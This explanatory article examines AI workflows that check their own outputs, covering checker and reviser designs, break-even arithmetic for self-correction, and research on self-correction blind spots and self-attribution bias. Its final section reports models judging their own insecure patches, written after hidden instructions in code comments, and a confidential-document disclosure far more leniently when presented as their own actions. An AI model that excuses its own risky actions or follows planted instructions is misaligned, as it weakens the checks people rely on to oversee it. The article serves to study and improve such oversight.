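# Bias and loss of oversight when AI workflows audit their own outputs

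## How a self-auditing AI workflow works

A self-auditing workflow is an AI process that checks its own outputs, and may correct them, before or instead of human review. Accounting, law and consulting firms use such workflows for document-heavy work. The workflows are usually built around a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in response to written instructions, or prompts. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, lists current and potential uses of AI tools that include matching supporting documents to samples, checking the arithmetic of financial statements and sorting contracts.

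In a self-auditing workflow, at least part of the checking relies on a model's judgement, whereas conventional software checks an output against a fixed rule. That judgement can be wrong for the same reasons as the work it checks. People who know that a check has already run may also look less carefully.

### One pass through the workflow

Suppose a firm uses an AI tool to extract the payment terms from 1,000 client contracts, meaning how many days the client has to pay and when the count starts. Suppose also that the tool gets 950 contracts right on its first attempt. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) compared language models on this kind of task, covering 26 fields per contract, including the payment term and the frequency of payment.

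The *producer* is the model or step that makes the first version of the output. Here it returns an entry such as "30 days from invoice" for each contract. The simplest design puts the whole contract into one prompt, as the test in *A Few Good Clauses* did. Long documents may need more steps. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a system that the German law firm GÖRG and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS are developing for legal review before a company acquisition. LEXI splits a long document into overlapping stretches of several pages, sends each to a separate model call, and then reconciles the answers in another call. So a model is already judging other model outputs before any formal check begins.

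The *checker* is the model or step that then judges the output. It receives the contract and the extracted term and returns a verdict, often with a reason. It can fail by passing a wrong term or by flagging a correct one. Its detection rate is the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. With a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the checker would flag 30 of the 50 wrong terms and 19 of the 950 correct ones.

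A *reviser* then rewrites what the checker flagged. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes a design in which the review becomes part of a new prompt that the model uses to generate an improved version. However, the new term may be right or wrong in a different way, and the reviser may also introduce errors into any of the 19 correct terms.

The *gate* is the rule that determines whether an output is released, sent back for revision or sent to a person. If the gate in the example skips revision and sends every flagged contract to a person, that person reviews 49 contracts. The other 951 are released, and 20 of them (about 2.1%) are wrong. The reviewer can't correct those 20 because they see only the flagged contracts.

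*HIRA* (2026) describes a gate for classifying documents in regulated industries. Software first retrieves a few similar documents whose categories are known. A verifier model then proposes a category and reports its confidence on a graded scale. The gate accepts the result only if the proposed category appears among those of the retrieved documents and the confidence reaches a set threshold. Everything else is queued for human review. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) formally defines the aim of such a gate as accepting as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among them at or below a chosen limit. With a 1% limit, the gate in the contract example would fail because its 951 released terms included more than the nine errors allowed.

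A gate that relies on a model's confidence can miss errors when the model gives a wrong answer without signaling doubt. This can happen in LEXI's first stage, where a model sorts documents into 72 types. The system can apply a single clear label directly, and it shows the lawyer a ranked list when several labels are plausible. Hübers and colleagues tested this stage on 73 documents from a real German transaction. With reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 left the main correct label out of its top three for about 8% of the documents. It returned an average of 1.06 labels per document, so at most 6% of the documents had more than one. Some of the misses therefore had only one label, and the ranked list would not have brought them to a lawyer's attention. With reasoning on, the model missed the main label for about 4% of the documents.

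In more autonomous systems, an LLM also manages the loop. This LLM, which the FRC calls the orchestrator, interprets the goal, plans the work, combines the results and decides when to repeat a step. The guidance describes a risk of drift, in which the original instruction can change in meaning as the system compresses earlier text to save space. Later rounds of feedback then steer the work toward a slightly different goal. Designers can limit this with fixed rules on when the system may repeat a step, and with control points, where a person must review or authorise the work before it continues.

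### How a language model writes, and how it judges

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

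The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, first to make the text in a huge collection of documents more probable, and then to make the model produce more of the answers that people or automated tests rate highly.

The model produces a verdict in the same way. If the prompt contains a contract, an extracted term and the question whether the term is right, "correct" and "incorrect" are possible continuations, and the model computes their probabilities from the same parameters it used for the extraction. For example, "net 30 EOM" in a contract means 30 days from the end of the month, but training may have left the model prone to read it as 30 days from the invoice. The model is then likely to make this mistake when it extracts the term and to accept the wrong reading when it checks it. According to the FRC's guidance, training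 data entirely determine what an LLM has learned, and the model cannot by itself ground its claims in real-world sources.

Such a check can still be useful. A checker can work on one clause where the producer had to search forty pages, and finding a mistake is sometimes easier than avoiding it. The FRC agrees that even the same LLM can meaningfully review its earlier output if the prompt gives it different priorities and objectives.

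### Four arrangements of the check

How much a check can add depends on what the checker shares with the producer.

In the first arrangement, the same model checks its work in the same conversation. After extracting the payment term, it receives another prompt to check its answer. Its earlier output, including any faulty reasoning, remains in the text it uses to reach its verdict. This design adds the least to the workflow because it needs only one more prompt.

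The second uses the same model, with the same parameters, in a fresh conversation. The checker receives the contract and the extracted term but not the reasoning behind the extraction, and the term need not be labelled as the model's own work. Outsiders may find this arrangement hard to recognise, because a firm can describe its system as a "writer" and a "critic" when both are the same model. The FRC observes that in many agentic systems a single LLM plays several roles in response to different prompts.

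In the third arrangement, a different model checks the output. It has different parameters and perhaps different training data, so it may catch errors that the producer's model tends to miss. Models sold under different brand names may still be similar, so how much they differ has to be measured.

The fourth is an external check, a test whose result does not depend on a model's judgement. For the contracts, a program could compare each extracted term with the due dates on the invoices in the billing system. LEXI contains a check of this kind. The model must quote the passage that supports its answer, and software then searches the document for the quotation. If the software does not find it, the lawyer sees no highlight on the source page. On CORD, a set of receipts that *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* treats as a hard case, fields with a located source were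 correct 35 percentage points more often than fields without one. Overall, only 49.0% of the fields that the model filled in were correct.

External checks catch only some errors, though. A quotation can be genuine while the answer is wrong, for instance because a later amendment changed the payment term. Many questions in professional work, such as whether a clause is unusually risky, cannot be checked against a database.

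Many systems combine more than one auditing arrangement. In *RevGuard* (2026), a system for editing documents with LLMs, one model turns an instruction into a list of requirements for the edit. A separately prompted verifier then reviews the list, a design the paper distinguishes from a model refining its own text. In a stress test, the verifier twice required the edit to preserve a piece of text that, because of extra escape characters, did not occur in the file. Part of the fix was a simple programmatic check, requiring no judgement, that keeps such a requirement only if the exact text is in the file.

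### Two meanings of bias

In statistics and engineering, bias is any systematic error, meaning error that leans in one direction and does not average out. A tool that always reads "net 30 EOM" as 30 days from the invoice is biased in this sense, even if the error harms no group of people more than another. The FRC's guidance appears to use the word this broadly when it notes that different models may have different biases.

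Algorithmic bias has a narrower meaning, which is that an automated system produces systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 contracts come from clients who write in a second language, and that 40 of the 50 errors are in their contracts. Their error rate is 20%, against 1.25% for everyone else, but overall accuracy is still 95%. If the firm sends payment reminders from this data, these clients will receive most of the mistaken ones. Such uneven accuracy is plausible, since Hübers and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLMs' ability to recognise names and other entities in legal texts varied considerably between languages and legal systems.

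An output can be both wrong and biased, and a checker that shares the producer's systematic errors may miss both problems. But a firm can reduce its overall error rate without narrowing the gap between groups.

### Checking that firms already delegate

*AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 90% of internal audit functions (the departments that test an organisation's own controls) use AI, and that 77% include assessments of AI in their audit plans. Using AI doesn't necessarily mean delegating the checking to it, but several announcements from 2026 do concern the checking itself.

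In June the start-up Cortea launched agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks) that review audit reports, financial statements and workpapers before an auditor signs them off. According to its press release, carried in IT Business Net's *Cortea raises €12M to help audit firms adopt AI* (2026), Cortea reviewed more than 4,000 reports in the last audit season, identified issues in every file and prepared findings for auditors to assess. A checker that finds issues in every file may be thorough or may raise many false alarms, and the company did not publish the detection or false-alarm rates needed to tell which.

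In July, Cherry Hill Advisory (2026), an internal audit and risk firm in New Jersey, announced a team of 19 AI agents organised around the stages of an audit, with audit quality among their tasks. It said that experienced practitioners lead every engagement. On 1 September, Gaetano (2026) reported in *Cherry Hill Advisory debuts AI agent-led EQAs* that the firm now offers external quality assessments by a team composed primarily of AI agents. An external quality assessment is an outside review of whether an internal audit department meets its profession's standards. If the department under review also relies on AI, AI agents may be assessing work that was itself done partly by AI.

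A legal case shows what can happen when someone relies on an automated check that does not exist. In August, lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that filings in a Los Angeles lawsuit contained cases invented by AI, according to LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026). Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports seven nonexistent cases in eight filings. The lawyer who used the AI had chosen a platform built for legal work. She said she had wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and that it checked citations itself. The platform's current documentation describes citation checking as a separate function, but that does not establish which features she had at the time.

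An external check against court records would have caught the invented cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project for doing this, and cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material.

### What firms stand to gain

Volume is a strong reason to automate checks. In announcing the worldwide introduction of AI agents in its audits, EY (2026) says its audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year across 160,000 engagements, which is more than any workforce could read. Speed is another reason. Cortea advertises cross-checks that take minutes instead of the hours people need, and a saving of several days of manual review per engagement. These are a vendor's figures, but it is believable that automation saves time.

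Coverage may be the best argument for auditing with AI. Auditors have long tested samples because they could not test everything. If five of 1,000 contracts contain a rare and costly clause, an auditor who draws 60 at random has a 73% chance of missing all five. A tool that reads every contract could find them. Human reviewers also miss things. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype that extracts rules from a lender's policies and tests each application against them. It found policy exceptions and missing information that manual reviewers had overlooked, and experts confirmed findings as valid. However, the prototype detected most but not all of the known exceptions, and the paper concludes that it cannot replace a full manual review.

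The FRC accepts this trade-off in principle. If an AI procedure could reduce the risk of a wrong audit opinion by far more than the alternatives, a firm may tolerate more faulty outputs from it, as long as the expected risk is still lower. The FRC also notes in its guidance that a procedure covering a whole population may give less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional detailed testing. For the 1,000 contracts, that means an answer for every client, but with less certainty about each than a careful reader could offer for the 60 in a sample.

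## When a round of self-correction improves the output and when it damages it

Whether a round of self-correction helps depends on how often the reviser corrects a wrong output, how often it makes a right one wrong, and how many outputs were right to begin with. Reitich (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *Correction and Corruption*, and it applies to any step that rewrites existing work.

### The break-even point

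Suppose a share p₀ of the producer's first versions are right. The reviser then makes a share c of the wrong outputs right (the correction rate) and a share γ of the right outputs wrong (the corruption rate). Wrong outputs make up 1 − p₀ of the total, so corrections add (1 − p₀)c to accuracy. Right outputs make up p₀, so corruptions take away p₀γ. Nothing else changes the count. If p₁ is the accuracy after revision, then

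p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

This is bookkeeping and holds exactly for any set of outputs that someone has marked right or wrong both before and after the revision. Accuracy rises when the first term is larger than the second, which means

c > γ × p₀ / (1 − p₀)

The ratio p₀ / (1 − p₀) is the number of right outputs for every wrong one. It grows quickly as the producer gets more accurate, so revision can do the most damage when the producer is accurate, because there are few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil.

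| Share right at first | Right outputs per wrong one | Highest corruption rate that a 40% correction rate can offset |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40% |
| 75% | 3 | 13.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

In the earlier example of 1,000 contracts, 950 payment terms are right and 50 are wrong. A reviser that corrects 40% of the wrong terms fixes 20. If its corruption rate is 4%, it also spoils 38 of the right terms, and the firm ends up with 932 right terms, 18 fewer than before. If the corruption rate is 2%, it spoils 19 and the firm ends up with 951, one more than before. Above a corruption rate of 1 in 19, or about 5.3%, even a reviser that fixed every error would leave the firm worse off.

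Letting the reviser change only the outputs that a checker flags limits the damage, because correct outputs that aren't flagged stay intact. The corruption rate is then at most the false-alarm rate. The checker described earlier flagged 19 correct terms, so the corruption rate would reach 2% only if the reviser spoiled all of them.

The identity gives a fixed contract and a spoiled one equal weight. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives a more general formula that multiplies corruptions by a weight and subtracts the cost of the extra computing. A firm that has already sent a client the right figure may well want a weight above one.

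Zhang's data also contain a good illustration of the base-rate effect. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus revised its answers on two sets of questions with similar rates: it corrected about 27% of its errors on both, and it spoiled 2.5% of its right answers on one and 3.4% on the other. On Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim, it had started at 64% and gained 7.3 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, it had started at 92.5%, and it ended with four fewer right answers out of 1,319. (A length limit cut off about half of the model's initial reasoning on GSM8K, so the result describes the model under that limit.)

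### Rates belong to a set-up, not to a model

Reitich measured both rates on 500 arithmetic problems with two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Llama 3.2 solved 419 of the problems by itself. It then attempted all 500 again with Mistral's worked solution to each in its prompt. This corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but corrupted 114 of its right ones, so accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Accuracy would have fallen even if all 81 wrong answers had been corrected.

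Reitich then reversed the roles. Mistral had solved only 173 problems by itself. With Llama's solutions in the prompt, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. Neither direction is strictly self-review, since the second attempt drew on another model's work, but a firm that used one result to predict the other would have been badly wrong.

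In a second experiment, Llama 3.2 wrote code for 960 small tasks, and 357 of its programs passed their unit tests, which automatically check whether code returns the expected results. Reitich then asked the model to revise those 357 programs. It broke 28 of them (7.8%) when the prompt contained only the task and its own program, and 100 (28%) when the prompt also included supporting material generated by Mistral. Because every program worked at the start, the experiment couldn't measure how many broken programs the model would have repaired with the extra material. The results do suggest that firms should be careful about adding one tool's notes to another tool's revision prompt, since extra context can make the output worse.

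The mix of work also affects how well these rates predict accuracy. Reitich used rates measured on some arithmetic problems to predict accuracy on others. When the new set contained problems of only one level of complexity, predictions from a single overall pair of rates were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for predictions from separate rates for each level. For the contract tool, rates measured on standard-form agreements may be a poor guide to its accuracy on negotiated ones.

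### From GPT-4 to newer models

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, the best-known negative result, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 GSM8K problems right at first, 183 after one round and 178 after two.

Those totals don't show how many answers were corrected and how many were corrupted. As Reitich points out, a net loss of eight could mean no corrections and eight corruptions, or nine corrections and 17 corruptions. In another version of the test, Huang and colleagues used the known answers to stop the model from revising anything that was already right. This made corruption impossible, and the score rose from 191 to 195. So GPT-4 could correct some of its mistakes when it had outside help identifying them.

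Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. A related weakness, the self-correction blind spot, is that models miss errors in their own text that they would fix in someone else's. Asking for a review can also push a model to change its answer for no good reason. GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice commonsense questions, where the wrong options often look relevant. Some gains in earlier research came from a poor first prompt. In a constrained writing task, a fuller first instruction raised the initial score to 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%. Firms can apply this finding by putting the review criteria in the first prompt before paying for a second one.

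Newer models do better, but not uniformly. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), Liu and Meng tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of general reasoning questions. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points from self-correction, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. A corruption rate below about 0.5% separated the models that gained or stayed level from those that lost accuracy.

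Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, but no commercial frontier models, on three tasks. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for reviewing yes/no answers about a passage. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under a neutral request to double-check. Instructions that pressed the model to switch its answer added more errors than corrections.

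*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. It tested four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 170 competition mathematics problems. Self-Refine, a method in which the model writes feedback on its own answer and then revises it, raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 50.3%. It corrected 17.3% of the wrong answers and corrupted 4.5% of the right ones. More of the first answers were wrong than right, so corrections outnumbered new errors. Applied to the 1,000 contracts, however, the same rates would fix nine terms and corrupt 43. The tests also ran with the models' extended reasoning switched off. With it on, the first answers would probably have been better, leaving fewer errors to correct.

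### What happens over several rounds

Many workflows repeat the loop until the checker is satisfied or a limit is reached. Liu and Meng describe this with a two-state Markov model, in which each output is either right or wrong and moves between the two states with fixed probabilities in every round. If pₜ is the accuracy after t rounds, then

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ(1 − γ) + (1 − pₜ)c

Accuracy stops changing when corrections and corruptions cancel out, which happens at

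p* = c / (c + γ)

The level p* does not depend on the producer's starting point, p₀. A producer that starts below p* gains from revision and one that starts above it loses, so the break-even condition amounts to whether p₀ is below p*. Yang, Zhang and colleagues derive a curve of the same form in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), where the distance to a final level shrinks by a constant factor each round. In the two-state model that factor is 1 − c − γ.

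For the contracts, a 40% correction rate and a 4% corruption rate bring accuracy to 90.9% in the long run. The number of correct terms falls from 950 to 932 after one round and 922 after two, then gradually approaches 909. With a 2% corruption rate, accuracy would settle at 95.2%, so repeated rounds would raise the number of correct terms from 950 to only about 952. To reach 99%, the firm would have to cut the corruption rate to 0.4%.

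Preventing corruption is therefore a natural place to start, and prompts can help. Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything. Its corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 percentage points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% corruption rate can't produce a 6.2-point loss in a single round, so the original loss must have built up over several. The prompt hardly affected models that rarely corrupted answers. Even with the prompt, the final answers were barely better than the first ones, and Liu and Meng think that raising the correction rate probably requires training.

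The model's weak point is its assumption that the two rates stay the same. The correction rate should fall in later rounds because the easy errors are fixed first. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six mostly small models for up to five rounds and found roughly this pattern in free-text answers. Accuracy rose in the first round or two, then levelled off or fell as the revisions drifted away from the question. Multiple-choice answers changed slowly, and a wrong first choice usually stayed wrong.

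DeepSeek V4 Pro was one exception in the tests by Zou and colleagues. With many errors left to fix, it rose from 38.8% to 42.9%, 45.9% and 51.2% over three rounds of Self-Refine, gaining the most in the last round.

### Are a stronger model's errors harder to fix?

The mistakes that stronger models still make may be harder for them to correct. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested this on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. When asked to verify their solutions, DeepSeek-Chat, which was initially right 94% of the time, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%), while GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku 43 of 148 (29%). Li's explanation is that weaker models make more calculation errors, which a second look can catch, while stronger models misread the problem or set it up wrongly, and repeat the mistake when they check.

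The idea is plausible, and in professional work it would mean that self-correction removes errors like typos but leaves misinterpretations. But the evidence is thin, because the confidence intervals overlap, with only 30 errors from DeepSeek-Chat, and the models classified their own error types. The three models are also old.

Newer data are mixed on whether more accurate models fix a smaller share of their own errors. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Their counts imply that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, by far the most accurate, fixed about 9% of its errors on the open-ended questions, the lowest share of the five, but 25% on the multiple-choice questions, the second highest. These results don't justify assuming that a better producer's errors are impossible to fix. Self-correction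 is still a concern for firms, because even at a constant correction rate, the break-even condition gets harder to meet as accuracy rises.

### Tasks where a second look helps

Self-correction helps most when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Stav and colleagues asked five models to find a set of true and false values that makes a long logical formula true. Finding the values can take a lot of searching, but checking them only requires going through the formula. All five models improved with a second look. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% and did not change any right answers to wrong ones.

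The same model's score on the multiple-choice part of BBEH barely changed, falling from 35.0% to 34.5%, even though the model fixed about 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 38% of its right ones. Across the BBEH tasks, gains tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65. That figure is only indicative because other language models rated how verifiable each task was.

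When a task has no single right answer, a model asked to reconsider its work may simply replace it. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell. The other four models improved, two of them significantly. Professional drafting can also have more than one right answer, and a model that rewrites nearly every memo it receives is probably not responding to errors. The share of outputs it changes is easy to monitor.

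One response is to revise only when a revision is likely to help. Zhang trained gates to predict this from the first answer. For one model on yes/no questions, always revising cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. For another model, always revising raised accuracy on Corr2Cause from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate blocked the revisions and accuracy stayed at 56.1%. These gate results are exploratory because Zhang could not confirm for every run that the training and test data were separate.

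### Training models to correct themselves

Training for self-correction is the most promising way to improve it without outside information. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, found no successful self-correction in general tasks from prompting alone, but did find success with large-scale fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

Zhang describes two later methods that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs. SCoRe trains a model over successive attempts at the same problem. S²R trains it to verify and correct its answers, with rewards for both the final result and the intermediate steps. In principle, such training can make a model repair wrong answers more often and spoil correct ones less often, since the trainer can reward repairs and penalise spoiled answers.

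The gains that Liu and Meng found for o3-mini fit this account, because OpenAI trained that model to reason at length before it answers. They don't prove it, since the models compared differ in many other ways. Rewards of this kind also need a reliable way to tell right from wrong during training, which is easiest to get in mathematics and programming. It is unclear how well the habit carries over to lease accounting or contract interpretation.

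### Loops with an external check

The same survey found that self-correction works well when reliable external feedback is available, and newer experiments agree. Zou and colleagues tested the self-review methods alongside their own system, AGPV, which breaks a solution into claims and checks them in order, using mathematics software where a claim needs exact computation. At the first claim that fails, AGPV stops, writes a diagnosis and has the model redo the solution from that point.

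| Method | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Final accuracy (42.2% at first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reflection (model reviews its own answer) | 10.2% | 4.2% | 46.3% |
| Self-Refine (model writes feedback, then revises) | 17.3% | 4.5% | 50.3% |
| ProgCo-Py (model checks the answer with Python code) | 13.2% | 1.0% | 49.4% |
| AGPV (model checks each claim, with software) | 38.7% | 1.7% | 63.8% |

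The two methods that run code turned far fewer right answers into wrong ones than the two that rely on the model's judgment. AGPV also used more tokens than Self-Refine (about 89,000 per problem against 36,000 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

Even so, about 30% of the solutions that passed AGPV's check had wrong final answers. Zou and colleagues prove that a solution is correct if it passes every check, provided the claims cover everything that matters and each check is reliable. A model chooses the claims and judges some of them itself, so neither condition is certain to hold.

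*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for models that translate problems into answer set programming, a language for logical rules that a solver can run. Repeated revision raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. But a program can run without errors and still describe the wrong problem, and 8.8% of the outputs that passed the check with Gemini 2.5 Flash were wrong, as were 12.4% with o4-mini.

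*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tested an external checker that interrupts a model while it is still reasoning. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on the answers where the checker intervened and did not measurably change on the rest. The checker could not catch errors in ordinary prose.

A recent case in mathematics shows what a complete check allows. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

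Nobody had to read the 17 million lines or trust Claude's opinion of them. People still had to check that the theorem stated in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, but that is a far smaller job. With a check like this, a workflow can try any number of revisions and keep only one that passes. The corruption rate is then zero, and any correction rate above zero is a gain.

### Which professional tasks have such a check

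Few professional tasks have a complete check, but many contain a part that software can test.

| Work | What an external check can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bank reconciliation | Whether each ledger entry matches a line on the bank statement | Whether an unmatched payment is a mistake, a timing difference or fraud |
| Financial statements | Whether the totals add up and the notes agree with the main statements | Whether an estimate, such as the value of a doubtful debt, is reasonable |
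| Tax return | Whether the calculation follows from the figures entered | Whether someone has classified a transaction correctly |
| Court filing | Whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the case supports the argument |
| Consulting report | Whether the figures match the source data | Whether the recommendation follows from them |

For the middle column, a firm can let the workflow revise freely, as long as the gate accepts only revisions that pass the test and leaves anything that had already passed unchanged. For the last column, the workflow again relies on a model's judgement, so the firm needs to know both rates before it lets a reviser overwrite anything.

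The gate should also be software, because a model may not act on the result of a check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a workflow in which models test whether the web addresses they cite are live. With GPT-5.1, 0.6% of the addresses in the final answers were dead. GPT-5-nano ran the same test but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final addresses were dead. A rule that deletes any address that fails the test would have removed the dead addresses, although a live page may still not support the claim that cites it.

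## Why a model misses errors in its own work

A model may approve its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, as when it misreads the payment term "net 30 EOM" both when producing the work and when checking it. But models also miss errors in their own work that they correct when the same words come from someone else. In those cases the model has the knowledge it needs, and the design of the workflow affects whether it uses that knowledge.

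Discussions of this problem often conflate three effects. The *self-correction blind spot* is a model's failure to correct an error in its own answer when it would correct the same error in a user's message. *Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to judge the same output more leniently when the conversation presents it as the model's own. *Self-preference bias* is a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. The first two depend on where the text appears in the conversation, so a firm can reduce them by moving the text. Self-preference bias may depend on the wording itself, in which case it would persist in a new conversation.

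### The self-correction blind spot

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with special markers showing where each user and model turn begins. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) used these markers to plant the same error either in the model's own turn, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, to which the model replied. Everything else was identical. When the planted answer to 1 + 1 was 3, for instance, a model corrected the error in the user's message but ended its own turn without comment.

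Tsui measured the gap by comparing how often a model still reached the right answer. If A(own) is that share when the error is in the model's turn and A(user) is the share when it is in the user's message, then

blind spot = 1 − A(own) / A(user)

If a model recovers from 60 of 100 errors in the user's message but from only 21 of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models without special training in long reasoning was 64.5%. The roughly 2,000 test items ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that could be tested this way, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

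Tsui planted the errors so that the two versions would match exactly, so the 64.5% figure doesn't show how often models miss errors they really made. Tsui separately tested real mistakes that models had left uncorrected. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes when Tsui presented them as coming from outside, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. If those rates held for the 50 wrong payment terms in the contract example, presenting the terms as someone else's work would lead the model to catch between two and five of them. The planted-error test also let the model simply continue the text, whereas a checker in a workflow is explicitly asked for a verdict.

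### Why adding "Wait" helps

Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. After a finished answer, the most probable next token is often the marker that ends the turn. "Wait" makes that marker unlikely, because text that follows the word usually reconsiders what came before. The model then re-examines its answer, which it was already able to do.

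Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five common collections of example answers, the typical answer contained no word of this kind, since people who write model answers rarely leave in a mistake and then correct it. In two collections generated by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Further training of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections cut its blind spot by 76.0%, and the reasoning models that Tsui tested had little or no blind spot. The improvement carried over to mathematics even though most of the added examples were not mathematical, which is good evidence for the training explanation.

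A theoretical paper, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), instead analyses how an error spreads through attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of the text. The two accounts may be compatible, since training also shapes attention.

Firms can't always use the "Wait" trick, because many commercial services don't let customers write into the model's turn. Firms can instead present the work as external. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models flagged errors more often when the work was presented this way than when they were told to distrust themselves. The experiment had only 30 trials per setting, and it assumed that something had already located the suspect step. Still, the result suggests that telling a model to "be sceptical of your own work" is a weak substitute for changing where the work appears.

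### Self-attribution bias

A checker's verdict can also depend on where the work appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions and code in three arrangements. In the baseline, the work appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" arrangement, it appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" arrangement, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply.

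The code-correctness test is the most informative because it has an objective answer. Models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software problems, and automated tests established which patches worked. AUROC measures how well the model's ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

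When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its AUROC was 0.99, meaning the chance of ranking a faulty patch above a working one was about 1 in 100. AUROC fell to 0.92 (about 1 in 12) when it rated a patch from its previous turn, and to 0.89 (about 1 in 9) when it rated one in the same turn. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, so a gate that releases everything above a threshold can let more faulty patches through.

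The effect can be larger where an action is risky. In one test, instructions hidden in code comments had led models to write insecure patches, and the models were five times more likely to approve such a patch when it was attributed to them. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

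### Why position matters more than a stated author

Khullar and colleagues also showed models insecure patches in a new conversation and changed only the statement about who wrote them. Telling a model that it or another model had written a patch typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Placing a patch in the model's own turn had a much larger effect, but mainly when the model had written it. The bias often disappeared when the patch in that turn came from another model. This rules out the idea that a follow-up question is enough to make a model rate generously.

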